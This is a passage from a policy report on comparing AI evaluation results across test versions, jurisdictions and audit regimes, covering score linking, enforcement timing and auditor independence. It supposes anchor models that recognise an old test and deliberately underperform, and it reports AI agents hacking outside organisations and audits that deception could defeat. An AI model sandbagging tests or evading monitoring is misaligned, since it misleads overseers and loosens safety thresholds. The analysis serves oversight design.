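| A1 | 70% | Not tested | Version 1, complete |
| A2 | 82% | 52% | Version 2, complete; adopted early |
| B1 | 78% | Not tested | Version 1, complete |
| B2 | 88% | 61% | Version 2, complete |
| C1 | 74% | Due by 30 June 2028 | Version 1, partial; computing limit never recorded |

Five models make ten possible pairs. Labels alone would let readers compare two of them, A1 with B1 on the old version and A2 with B2 on the new one. Dual reporting adds four more, because A2 and B2 now have old-version scores as well:

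- A1 and A2, which shows A's progress
- B1 and B2, which shows B's progress
- A1 and B2
- A2 and B1

These four comparisons require two extra runs of the old test. The four pairs that include C1 still can't be compared reliably, because a different computing limit could have changed C1's score.

If C tests its model properly by the deadline and gets 44% on the new version, readers can also compare C1 with A2 and B2, which brings the comparable pairs to eight out of ten. Contrary to the first table, C1 is less capable than B2. Readers still can't compare C1 with A1 or B1 unless the developers test more of the old models. If C instead withdraws the model and has never published its weights, readers will have only the old score and its label.

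Comparable results can still be too close to tell apart. If the results are treated as independent samples, A2 and B2 differ by 6 points on the old version of the test and by 9 points on the new one, each with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that B2 did better than A2, but only because both developers ran the new version. The old version had fewer exercises and left less room for the best models to differ.

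### Reports that serve more than one jurisdiction

A developer that operates in several jurisdictions may have to report under several laws. A crosswalk, a table that matches each requirement in one law with its nearest equivalent in another, lets the developer reuse its answers. CSIS's comparison of what the laws cover provides much of the material for a crosswalk.

| Requirement | California | New York | EU | Can one answer serve all three? |
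|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required from large developers | Required from large developers | Required in the Code of Practice | Mostly, if it covers every required risk |
| Risks covered | Catastrophic harm | Catastrophic harm | Also large-scale manipulation and violations of rights | The EU answer needs extra sections |
| Serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | Deadline depends on severity | Only if it meets the earliest deadline |

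A developer facing different deadlines could send its first report to every regulator by the earliest deadline. But a regulator that expected the results of two weeks of investigation might then get only a page of preliminary facts, and the developer would have to follow up with a dated update.

A crosswalk matches topics, so it can hide differences in method. For example, California and the EU both call for a cyber risk assessment. If a developer used ten attempts in one assessment and a single attempt in the other, the crosswalk would put them on the same row even though their results weren't comparable. The crosswalk should therefore link to the core fields for each test and mark each match as full, partial or missing.

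Recognition goes further than a crosswalk. One regulator accepts a report prepared under another's law in place of the one its own law requires. This would save the most work, but it often makes sense in only one direction. CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law. A full EU report might therefore satisfy most of California's requirements, while a California report would leave out some risks that the EU rules cover. Many of the smaller models covered by the EU would also have no California report to submit.

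A regulator can avoid this problem by accepting part of a report written for another jurisdiction. The EU could accept the cyber section of a California report if the test met EU standards, and ask the developer separately about manipulation. Illinois already sets a similar condition, on audits, for accepting a federal standard in place of its own.

Each recognition agreement also needs to name the version of the rule it recognises. If California loosened its rule after the EU had recognised it, an open-ended agreement would loosen the EU's rule too, without the EU deciding to. If either side makes an important change to its rule, the agreement should therefore lapse after a short review period. The developer should also formally file the accepted report with both regulators, so that each can act under its own law if the report turns out to be false.

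## Linking scores when an evaluation changes

Dual reporting helps readers compare only the models that took both versions of a test. Most models will take just one, because developers withdraw old models and stop running old tests. Linking uses the models that took both to estimate how the others would have scored on the version they missed.

Applying a safety framework requires the same estimate. If a developer has promised to add safeguards once a model scores 50% on the old test, someone has to estimate which score on the new test corresponds to 50% on the old one.

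### Choosing anchors and running both versions

Anchors can be models or questions. Questions take fewer resources to use because every model answers them, whichever version of the evaluation it takes, but they are more likely to leak into training data the longer they stay in use.

Anchor questions should cover the scores that decisions depend on. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* calculates how much a question reveals about ability by multiplying the chance of a right answer by the chance of a wrong one. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a question, the result is 0.25. At 95% it is about 0.05, so the question reveals about a fifth as much. The best anchor questions are therefore those that models near a decision threshold solve about half the time.

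Anchor models should come from several developers. If they all come from one, the link may reflect how that developer trains its models and could be wrong for models from other developers.

The testers then run both versions of the evaluation on each anchor with the same model version, harness, time limits, number of attempts and scoring rules, since changing any of these can move a score by itself. They should repeat the runs to reduce the effect of luck. This is easier than with school tests in one respect, because a pupil may learn from the first of two similar tests, while a model starts afresh each time unless someone trains it in between.

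### A linear link

The simplest way to relate the two versions is to assume that a model's distance from the average, measured in standard deviations, is the same on both. (The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are.) The formula is:

`new = mean_new + (sd_new / sd_old) × (old − mean_old)`

Suppose five models take both versions of a cyber test. Their scores average 40 on the old version, with a standard deviation of 14.1, and 30 on the new version, with a standard deviation of 13.4. The ratio of the new standard deviation to the old is about 0.948.

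| Anchor | Old score | New score | New score from the formula | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 11.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 30 | 23 | 20.5 | +2.5 |
| C | 40 | 28 | 30.0 | −2.0 |
| D | 50 | 41 | 39.5 | +1.5 |
| E | 60 | 48 | 49.0 | −1.0 |

An old threshold of 50 is 10 points above the old average. Multiplying 10 by 0.948 and adding the new average of 30 gives a new threshold of about 39.5.

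Using the formula in reverse turns 39.5 back into 50. Ordinary regression, which finds the line that best predicts new scores from old ones, doesn't have this property. Regression gives 39.4 here, so the choice hardly matters, but the gap widens when the anchors lie further from the line.

### A model near the threshold

Suppose a sixth model takes only the new test and scores 41, which is 1.5 points above the converted threshold. Anchor B did 2.5 points better on the new test than the formula predicts. If the sixth model did too, it would have scored about 49 on the old test, just under the old threshold. So the developer can't tell from the link alone whether its promise to add safeguards applies.

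The anchors' differences from the line understate the likely error for a new model, because the formula was fitted to those same five models. A standard small-sample calculation gives a new model a 95% range of about 8 points either side of the line. With 20 anchors scattered to the same degree, the range would be about 5 points either side. Adding anchors helps only up to a point, because it can't remove the real differences between what the two versions measure.

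A simple check is to leave out one anchor at a time and recalculate the threshold. In this example, the threshold then ranges from 38.8 to 40.4, so no single model determines it. A developer or regulator should publish the converted threshold along with this range, the number of anchors and each anchor's distance from the line.

For models that score close to the threshold, the best remedy is to run the old test as well, which gives a direct answer if that test still works. When that isn't possible, the rule should specify in advance how to treat scores within the margin of error. For severe risks, a regulator could require safeguards at scores of 37 or higher, since adding them unnecessarily is usually less harmful than leaving them out when they are needed.

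Converting a threshold keeps it about as strict as before, but doesn't show that it was set at the right level. Suppose experts chose 50 because models at that level could break into a small company's network. If the new test also covers hiding an intrusion, a model that scores 39.5, the converted threshold, may have a different mix of skills. Experts should look at what models near the converted threshold can do and reset it if necessary. The converted figure can serve in the meantime.

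### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A straight line works badly when scores approach 0% or 100%, and fitting one requires scores from models that took both tests. Item response models, which come from educational testing, can overcome both limits. They estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together on one scale.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks. Their formula for a model's expected score is:

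`score = σ(α × (C − D))`

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. σ is an S-shaped function that converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

In the invented example below, α is 2 for both tests, the old test has a difficulty of 1.5, and the new one has a difficulty of 2.5.

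| Capability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 12% |
| 2.0 | 73% | 27% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 95% | 73% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 88% |

A threshold of 73% on the old test corresponds to a capability of 2.0, and so to a threshold of 27% on the new test. The old test separates models less well as their capability rises. Between capabilities of 3.0 and 3.5, scores rise by 3 points on the old test and 15 on the new one.

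The method can also link tests that have no models in common. If one model took tests 1 and 2, and another took tests 2 and 3, test 2 links tests 1 and 3. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer because such models add little overlap.

Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the researchers fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its α to 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is at 1.60, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Using another benchmark instead changed the results very little.

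Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks and rescales the results. Its website converts an index value back into the score that a typical model with that value would get on each benchmark. A regulator could convert a threshold the same way, from the old test to the index and then to the new test.

The conversion would be rough, though. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts METR's time horizon fairly well, explaining about 85% of the variation in its logarithm. But in their formula, an error of 0.1 in capability, which is smaller than the gap between o3 and GPT-5, changes the predicted horizon by about 45%.

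A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Only one of the 38 benchmarks, Cybench, is specifically about hacking, so a model that is average overall could be unusually good at hacking without the index showing it. A safety regulator would need a separate scale for each danger, and there may be too few tests to build these scales.

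Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because results for individual questions often aren't public. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any information. Many of the scores also came from outside sources that didn't test every model in the same way. A regulator could avoid both problems by collecting answers to individual questions under fixed conditions.

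### METR's new tasks and corrected statistics

In January 2026, METR replaced the task suite behind its time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR didn't convert the old results with a formula, but re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new suite. It listed old and new values for seven of them:

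| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | +55% |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |

The models stayed in the same order, but no single percentage would convert the old values to the new ones. A linear link between the logarithms of the values does better; logarithms are needed because the values differ so much in size. Fitted to these seven models, however, the link gives Claude Opus 4.5 a new horizon of about 7 hours 26 minutes, some 40% above what METR found. That is within METR's 95% confidence interval for the model, about 3 to 12 hours, so the link isn't clearly wrong, but it's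 a poor substitute for running the test.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, so it also ran the old tasks on the new software for five models to separate the two effects. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 289 minutes to 270 with the new software, then rose to 320 with the new tasks. The overall rise therefore seems to come from the tasks, though changes of this size could be due to chance.

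The new suite also raised the estimated speed of progress. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, although the two sets of models weren't quite the same. This raised the implied growth over a year from roughly 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. A regulator that had set its lead times by the old trend would have had to reconsider them, even though the models themselves hadn't changed.

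METR maintained its longer trend by using old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it didn't re-test. It labels these points on its chart, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps both the old and new estimates available. Readers can check how much a conclusion depends on combining them.

In March, METR found a mistake in its statistics. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software estimates each model's horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths. An unnecessary penalty in the calculation had made the curves too shallow, and removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR needed no anchors or new tests for this correction because it could recalculate from the results it still had.

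The same analysis found that estimates become fragile near the top of a test's range. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. If it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, that estimate would have fallen to about 9 hours, because the fitted curve would have become steeper and METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve's upper end. If a law set a threshold at ten hours, the model's results on very easy tasks could have determined which side of it the model fell on.

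### Correcting FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338 of the original 350. Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43.

Before an AI-assisted review of the benchmark, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. By May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third.

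Errors of this kind put a hidden ceiling on scores. If the answer key is wrong for a fifth of a test's questions, a perfect model will score about 80%, and a safety threshold of 85% could never take effect, however dangerous the models became. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrected version ranked models in much the same order but gave them higher scores across the board. A fixed threshold would therefore have needed adjusting.

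Of the 50 original Tier 4 problems, 31 appear unchanged in the new version and can serve as anchor questions. If a model's score rises on the corrected problems but not on these, the corrections explain the rise. If it also rises on the unchanged problems, the model or the testing conditions have probably changed as well. The comparison would be imprecise, because one more right answer among 31 problems adds about 3 points.

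Epoch AI had handled smaller changes case by case, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In January 2026 it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. It re-marked the saved answers to one problem because the marking had been wrong, then corrected the wording of the other and gave it again to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. The remaining models kept their old scores, which saved effort and could have understated each score by at most one problem out of 48.

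In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as much text to work with, because more of them were reaching the limit. It re-tested only a selection of recent, high-scoring models, so older results still reflect the tighter limit. Gaps between old and new models may therefore look larger than they are, though models that never reached the old limit would have gained little from the change.

### How PISA reports the error in a link

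PISA is the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds in science, reading and mathematics. In 2015 most countries moved the test from paper to computer, and governments wanted to know whether their pupils' results had improved since earlier rounds.

The OECD prepared for the change with a large trial, described in *The PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study*. In the trial, 58 national centres randomly assigned pupils within each school to different groups. One group answered questions from earlier rounds on paper, another answered the same questions on computers, and a third tried new questions. Because the assignment was random, the first two groups should have been equally able on average, so any consistent difference between their results would come from the computer.

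Questions that were hard on paper were generally hard on computers too, with a correlation of 0.94. The OECD took this as a sign that both formats measured the same abilities. But a correlation can be high even when difficulty shifts. If every question had become 10 points harder on a computer, the correlation would be perfect and every country would seem to have declined.

The OECD therefore compared several explanations. In the first, the computer made every question harder or easier by the same amount. In the second, the effect varied between questions, and some showed none. In the third, it also varied between pupils. The second explanation fitted better than the first and almost as well as the more complicated third. So questions with no detectable effect could serve as anchors, while the rest needed a separate difficulty for each format.

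Even a careful link leaves some error, and the OECD publishes an estimate of it. The OECD recalculated countries' earlier averages on the new scale and compared them with the averages it originally published, according to its *Corrigenda PISA 2015 Volume I*. The link error measures how much the two sets differ.

Anyone comparing results over time has to combine the link error with the ordinary sampling error. Suppose a country's average falls from 500 to 490, and each average has a standard error of 3 points. The margin of error for the change is then about 8 points, so the fall looks real. With a link error of 4 points, the combined standard error is √(3² + 3² + 4²), or 5.8, and the margin grows to about 11 points. The fall could be due to chance and the change of scale. The link error doesn't affect comparisons between countries in the same year, since they all took the same version.

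Critics doubted that the adjustment was enough. FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA still a fair basis for comparison* (2018) reports that applying the essence of the OECD's correction to the trial data reduced the gap between paper and computer groups, but that gaps of 10 points remained relatively common. The OECD replied, in Tes' *More doubts cast on reliability of Pisa scores*, that it hadn't designed the trial to measure effects in individual countries. Both may be right, because the trial was large enough to estimate the average effect but not to measure well how much a single country's effect could differ from it.

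AI developers could be in the same position as those countries. A new test might favor one company's models over another's, even if the link appears accurate on average. Whoever publishes a link should show the anchors' distances from the line separately for each developer. If one company's models all lie on the same side of the line, its converted scores need a correction or a warning. AI testers will also have far less data than the OECD, which had about 3,000 answers for each question, so they should expect wider margins of error.

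### When linking fails

No formula can link tests that measure different things. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an example from an attempt to put humans and models on one scale. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. No single number can rank both groups correctly on both tests, so the project used four scales.

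A regulator would face this problem if it replaced a written virology exam with a test in which an agent plans and orders a laboratory experiment. The anchors would lie far from any line, because knowing virology and carrying out a long task are different skills. The regulator would do better to start a new series with its own threshold, and keep the written exam for as long as people need the old series.

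Leaked questions distort a link, and the distortion may not be obvious. In the linear example, if leaked questions had raised anchor D's old score from 50 to 60, the converted threshold would fall from 39.5 to 36.7. That one contaminated result would make the new rule stricter for every developer. If questions from the new test had leaked instead, the threshold would tend to rise.

Testers can look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on questions its developer could have seen with its scores on questions the developer couldn't. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the 48 problems, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't have seen. If access had made no difference, about three of the eight would have come from that group,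 so there's no sign that the model benefited, though eight problems are too few to be sure.

METR's similar check was harder to interpret. When METR removed the tasks whose descriptions are public, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the model did better on them because it is good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of them involve. A large gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that tasks leaked.

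A test is saturated when the best models score at or near the maximum. Once several anchor models score 98% or more on the old version, their scores no longer show which is more capable, so they can't be used to link the old version to the new one. Tests that are too hard cause the same problem when models score near the bottom. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because so few models have done well on them. A regulator should introduce a replacement while leading models still score in the middle of both tests. That period can be short. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated only weeks after its release.

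Anchors can also disappear. METR left many models out of its new suite, partly because some were no longer available. It used the old software to run the new tasks on an early GPT-4 and on o1-preview before OpenAI retired them. A regulator could require developers to give a few weeks' notice before withdrawing an anchor, so that testers can run the next version of the test on it. Models with published weights are more dependable anchors because a testing institute can keep its own copy, but they may be too weak to anchor the top of the range.

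The hardest failure to detect would come from models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. A well-known old test might be easier to recognise than a new one. Suppose anchor D recognised the old cyber test, held back, and scored 30 instead of 50, but did its best on the new test and scored 41. The converted threshold would rise from 39.5 to 43.8, and other companies' models could become more capable before their developers had to add safeguards.

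In that case D would lie about 17 points from the line, so testers would probably notice it and could leave it out. But if all five anchors held back on the old test, they might still form a neat line and the published error would look small. Adding more anchors of the same kind wouldn't help. Testers would have to disguise some of the old questions, for instance by changing the names and setting but not the problem, and see whether the models' scores went up.

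## Enforcing, checking and revising the timetable

Comparable results are only useful if developers publish them, and some developers won't publish them in full unless someone checks. A rule-maker has to decide when penalties begin, who checks developers' claims, and how to change a date that turns out to be wrong.

### Why penalties may start later

A gap between the effective date and the enforcement date gives developers and the regulator time to learn. When developers first apply a rule, they find out which parts are unclear, and they are more willing to show a regulator unfinished work if it can't lead to a fine. The regulator can read the first reports, correct common misunderstandings and hire investigators before it has to bring a case.

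If enforcement begins after the rules take effect, developers may treat the enforcement date as the real deadline. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year and nobody can fine developers for the first year. A developer that waits saves $2 million, while a rival that complies on time spends the money and gives critics material to use against it.

Some breaches that occur before enforcement begins may also never be punished. The duty to have a safety framework is continuous, so a developer that still has none on the enforcement date is in breach on that date. But a developer that missed a 15-day incident-reporting deadline six months before that date may never face a penalty. A law can address this by requiring developers to keep records from the effective date and to file any missing incident reports on the enforcement date.

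### The EU's year without fines

For general-purpose models, the EU left a year between the two dates. The AI Office promised to be patient with signatories of the Code of Practice during that year. According to a 2025 summary on LexBlog, it also seemed to expect providers to cooperate informally and report on their compliance without being asked, even during model training. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls the supervision in this period very cooperative, though he saw it from the providers' side as a lawyer who represents them.

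On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents from providers, evaluate a model itself if their answers are insufficient, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The detailed procedure came slightly late. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August as the day the regulation on evaluations and fines entered into force. For the eight days before that, the Commission could in principle have fined a company without detailed rules on how it could see the file and respond. The delay did no obvious harm, but a long one would have made the enforcement date meaningless.

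The AI Office soon sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models in use. The other went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks.

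Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the first set went to about 10 companies and the second to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq gives more than 30 for the second set, but that may be the total for both sets.

The second set is the best evidence of how informal supervision worked during the year. Informal supervision reached the companies that wanted to cooperate, but by the enforcement date about 20 others had neither published the summary nor talked to the regulator. Some of them may not have broken the law, since providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

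Voluntary disclosure also fell short at companies that cooperated. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) repeats, without independent confirmation, Euronews' report that both companies had already handed over documents but the AI Office judged them insufficient. TVN24 reports that Virkkunen confirmed sending requests to both companies.

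A gap before fines become available can make harmful conduct harder to penalise. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July 2026, about three weeks before the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August. A company could challenge a fine for conduct that ended before that date, but the Commission can still ask whether the weaknesses behind the attack remain.

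Companies may also argue that the Act doesn't cover testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the AI Office could act after an escape but couldn't inspect the containment beforehand, when an inspection would be more useful. The Commission's guidelines give the AI Office a stronger basis for acting before an escape if the developer plans to sell the model, since the duties for those models begin during training.

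The AI Office's capacity is another limit. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the office has about 125 staff and that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the office has far too few staff. The Commission has since begun building its own secure test environments, and the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. On 9 October the Commission convened its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Requests for information are only a preliminary step, so it is too early to tell whether the threat of fines has changed what developers do.

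### South Korea's open-ended grace period

South Korea is delaying fines under its AI Basic Act for at least a year but has not given companies a date when fines could begin, so a company may reasonably guess that the delay will be extended. The EU wrote its enforcement date into law, so companies knew when fines would become possible.

The science ministry also said that during the grace period it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. This spares companies much work, but it means the ministry learns mostly from companies that ask it for help. A regulator could instead investigate from the first day and hold back only the fines.

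The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer. The end of the grace period will therefore matter less to such companies than the ministry's power to order them to correct a breach.

### What enforcement added in accounting

Accounting offers evidence on how much a standard achieves without enforcement. Many countries made international accounting standards compulsory from 2005, and in some of them shares became easier to trade afterwards. Several countries had also tightened enforcement at about the same time, so either change could explain the gain, although supporters credited the standards.

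In *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) tried to separate the effect of adopting the standards from the effect of tighter enforcement. They measured how easily investors could trade companies' shares before and after adoption, and compared countries that had also tightened enforcement with countries that had only adopted the standards. They also looked at companies that came under tighter enforcement without switching standards at the same time.

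| | Company switched standards | Company didn't switch |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement tightened | Shares became easier to trade | Similar gain |
| Enforcement unchanged | Little gain | Baseline for comparison |

The average effect across all the countries that adopted the standards was small. The gains were concentrated in five European countries that had also substantially changed enforcement: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Countries that adopted the standards without those changes saw little benefit, even if they had strong legal systems.

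The study doesn't prove that enforcement caused the gains. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that a government that tightens enforcement may also be making other, unobserved changes that could be responsible. Ease of trading also measures investors' confidence, which is very different from the safety of an AI model. But the result fits the earlier finding by Daske and colleagues that companies can adopt a standard in name only, and it gives reason to doubt that reporting rules will achieve much before anyone enforces them.

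The study also suggests that introducing penalties later than duties can help show which of them changed companies' behaviour. The EU could compare model reports from early 2026, when providers had duties but faced no fines, with reports from 2027. It would need to allow for other changes, including the public reaction to the summer's incidents.

### What an audit can establish

A regulator with 125 staff can't check every claim itself, so most timetables rely on outside auditors at some point. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. The dates and costs are the paper's estimates from January 2026.

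| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Feasible from | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through an outside connection, and a few internal documents | Deliberate concealment; abilities that need skilled elicitation | Now | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
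| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, computing records, internal messages about safety | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware, and sites at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI now and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These might be companies that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. The dates for the top two levels depended on large investments beginning soon, so a legislature shouldn't write either level into law before someone has tried it.

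Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and could gain from compulsory audits. They also call their cost estimates very uncertain. Even so, the cost looks modest. A $1 million audit would cost a developer just above Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold about 0.2% of its revenue.

Illinois's annual compliance audits don't correspond exactly to any level on this scale. They cover the whole company, as AAL-2 audits do, but auditors don't have to test a model or spend months on the work. One auditor could rely mainly on the company's written statements and another on logs and interviews, and both might satisfy the law. According to the National Law Review, developers must publish a redacted version of the audit report and a summary of its findings within 30 days of receiving the report. The state could require that summary to name the level of assurance.

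Brundage and colleagues propose examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing behaviour automatically. They also want auditors to list the conditions each finding depends on, so that the finding lapses when those conditions change. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, and the developer replaces the filter in May. That finding would lapse, but a finding about who approves releases would stand until the next annual audit.

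### Evaluators' time and independence

In September 2026 California's Governor Newsom signed two laws, one setting standards for independent verification organisations and the other creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators inside the leading companies and whether it should define an adequate audit. Illinois instead set a date for audits and left developers to find auditors who meet its criteria. Regulating auditors before requiring audits, as California is doing, is safer for quality, but it delays the demand that would persuade people to enter the profession.

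The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an industry figure in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. They also have little power over the companies they examine. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before release and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that independent evaluations often need at least 20. If a law requires an outside test but sets no minimum time, a developer could comply with a four-day test.

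Evaluators who depend on developers for access have a reason to be lenient. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Business ties add to the problem. NPR reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools.

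Refusing payment from AI companies helps, but an auditor can still have other ties to them. METR takes no money from AI companies for its work, but it has disclosed that free use of their models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some of its own staff have close personal relationships with company employees. Since few people have the necessary skills, a rule that excluded everyone with such connections might leave nobody to do the audits.

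Accountants limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client. Brundage and colleagues cite benchmarks of 10% or 15% of annual fees and doubt that frontier AI auditors could meet them. A firm that audits only frontier developers and charges them equal fees would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. There are only a dozen or so developers, so such a firm would have to audit most of them.

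A shared fund would avoid this. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. She compares the present system to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Someone other than the developer would also have to choose the evaluator, because otherwise evaluators would still compete to please the companies that pick them.

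Legal requirements can encourage superficial work. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan replies that strong requirements prevent companies from testing just for show. Her point holds if the law specifies what companies are most likely to skimp on, such as time, access and the right to publish.

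Access alone isn't enough (Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026), because an evaluator could spend months in a company's office and still establish little. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, which gives outsiders evidence they can weigh. An audit report should also list the requests for access that the company refused. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion from any refusal without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

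Even evaluators with good access can't be sure how a model will behave outside their tests. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the settings tested. A law therefore shouldn't let a developer present a passed audit as proof that its model is safe.

### Counting auditors before fixing a date

The EU set a deadline for recertifying medical devices without enough certifiers to meet it. Under a 2017 regulation, manufacturers needed new certificates from notified bodies, organisations that governments authorise to check products. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. By October 2022, the notified bodies had received about 8,100 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates, according to the Commission's January 2023 proposal to extend the deadline. At that rate, they would have issued only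 about 7,000 by the deadline.

In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk medical devices and the end of 2028 for others, because hospitals might otherwise have lost devices that patients needed. To get the extra time, a manufacturer had to apply for a certificate by May 2024, sign an agreement with a notified body by September 2024, and avoid significant changes to the device's design or purpose.

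A legislature can do the same calculation for AI audits before it picks a date. Suppose eight developers each need an audit that takes eight people four months. The audits need 64 auditors if they all start together, but only about 22 if they are spread evenly over a year. If 50 people are qualified, but 20 of them own shares in a developer or recently worked for one, the remaining 30 can handle staggered audits but not simultaneous ones.

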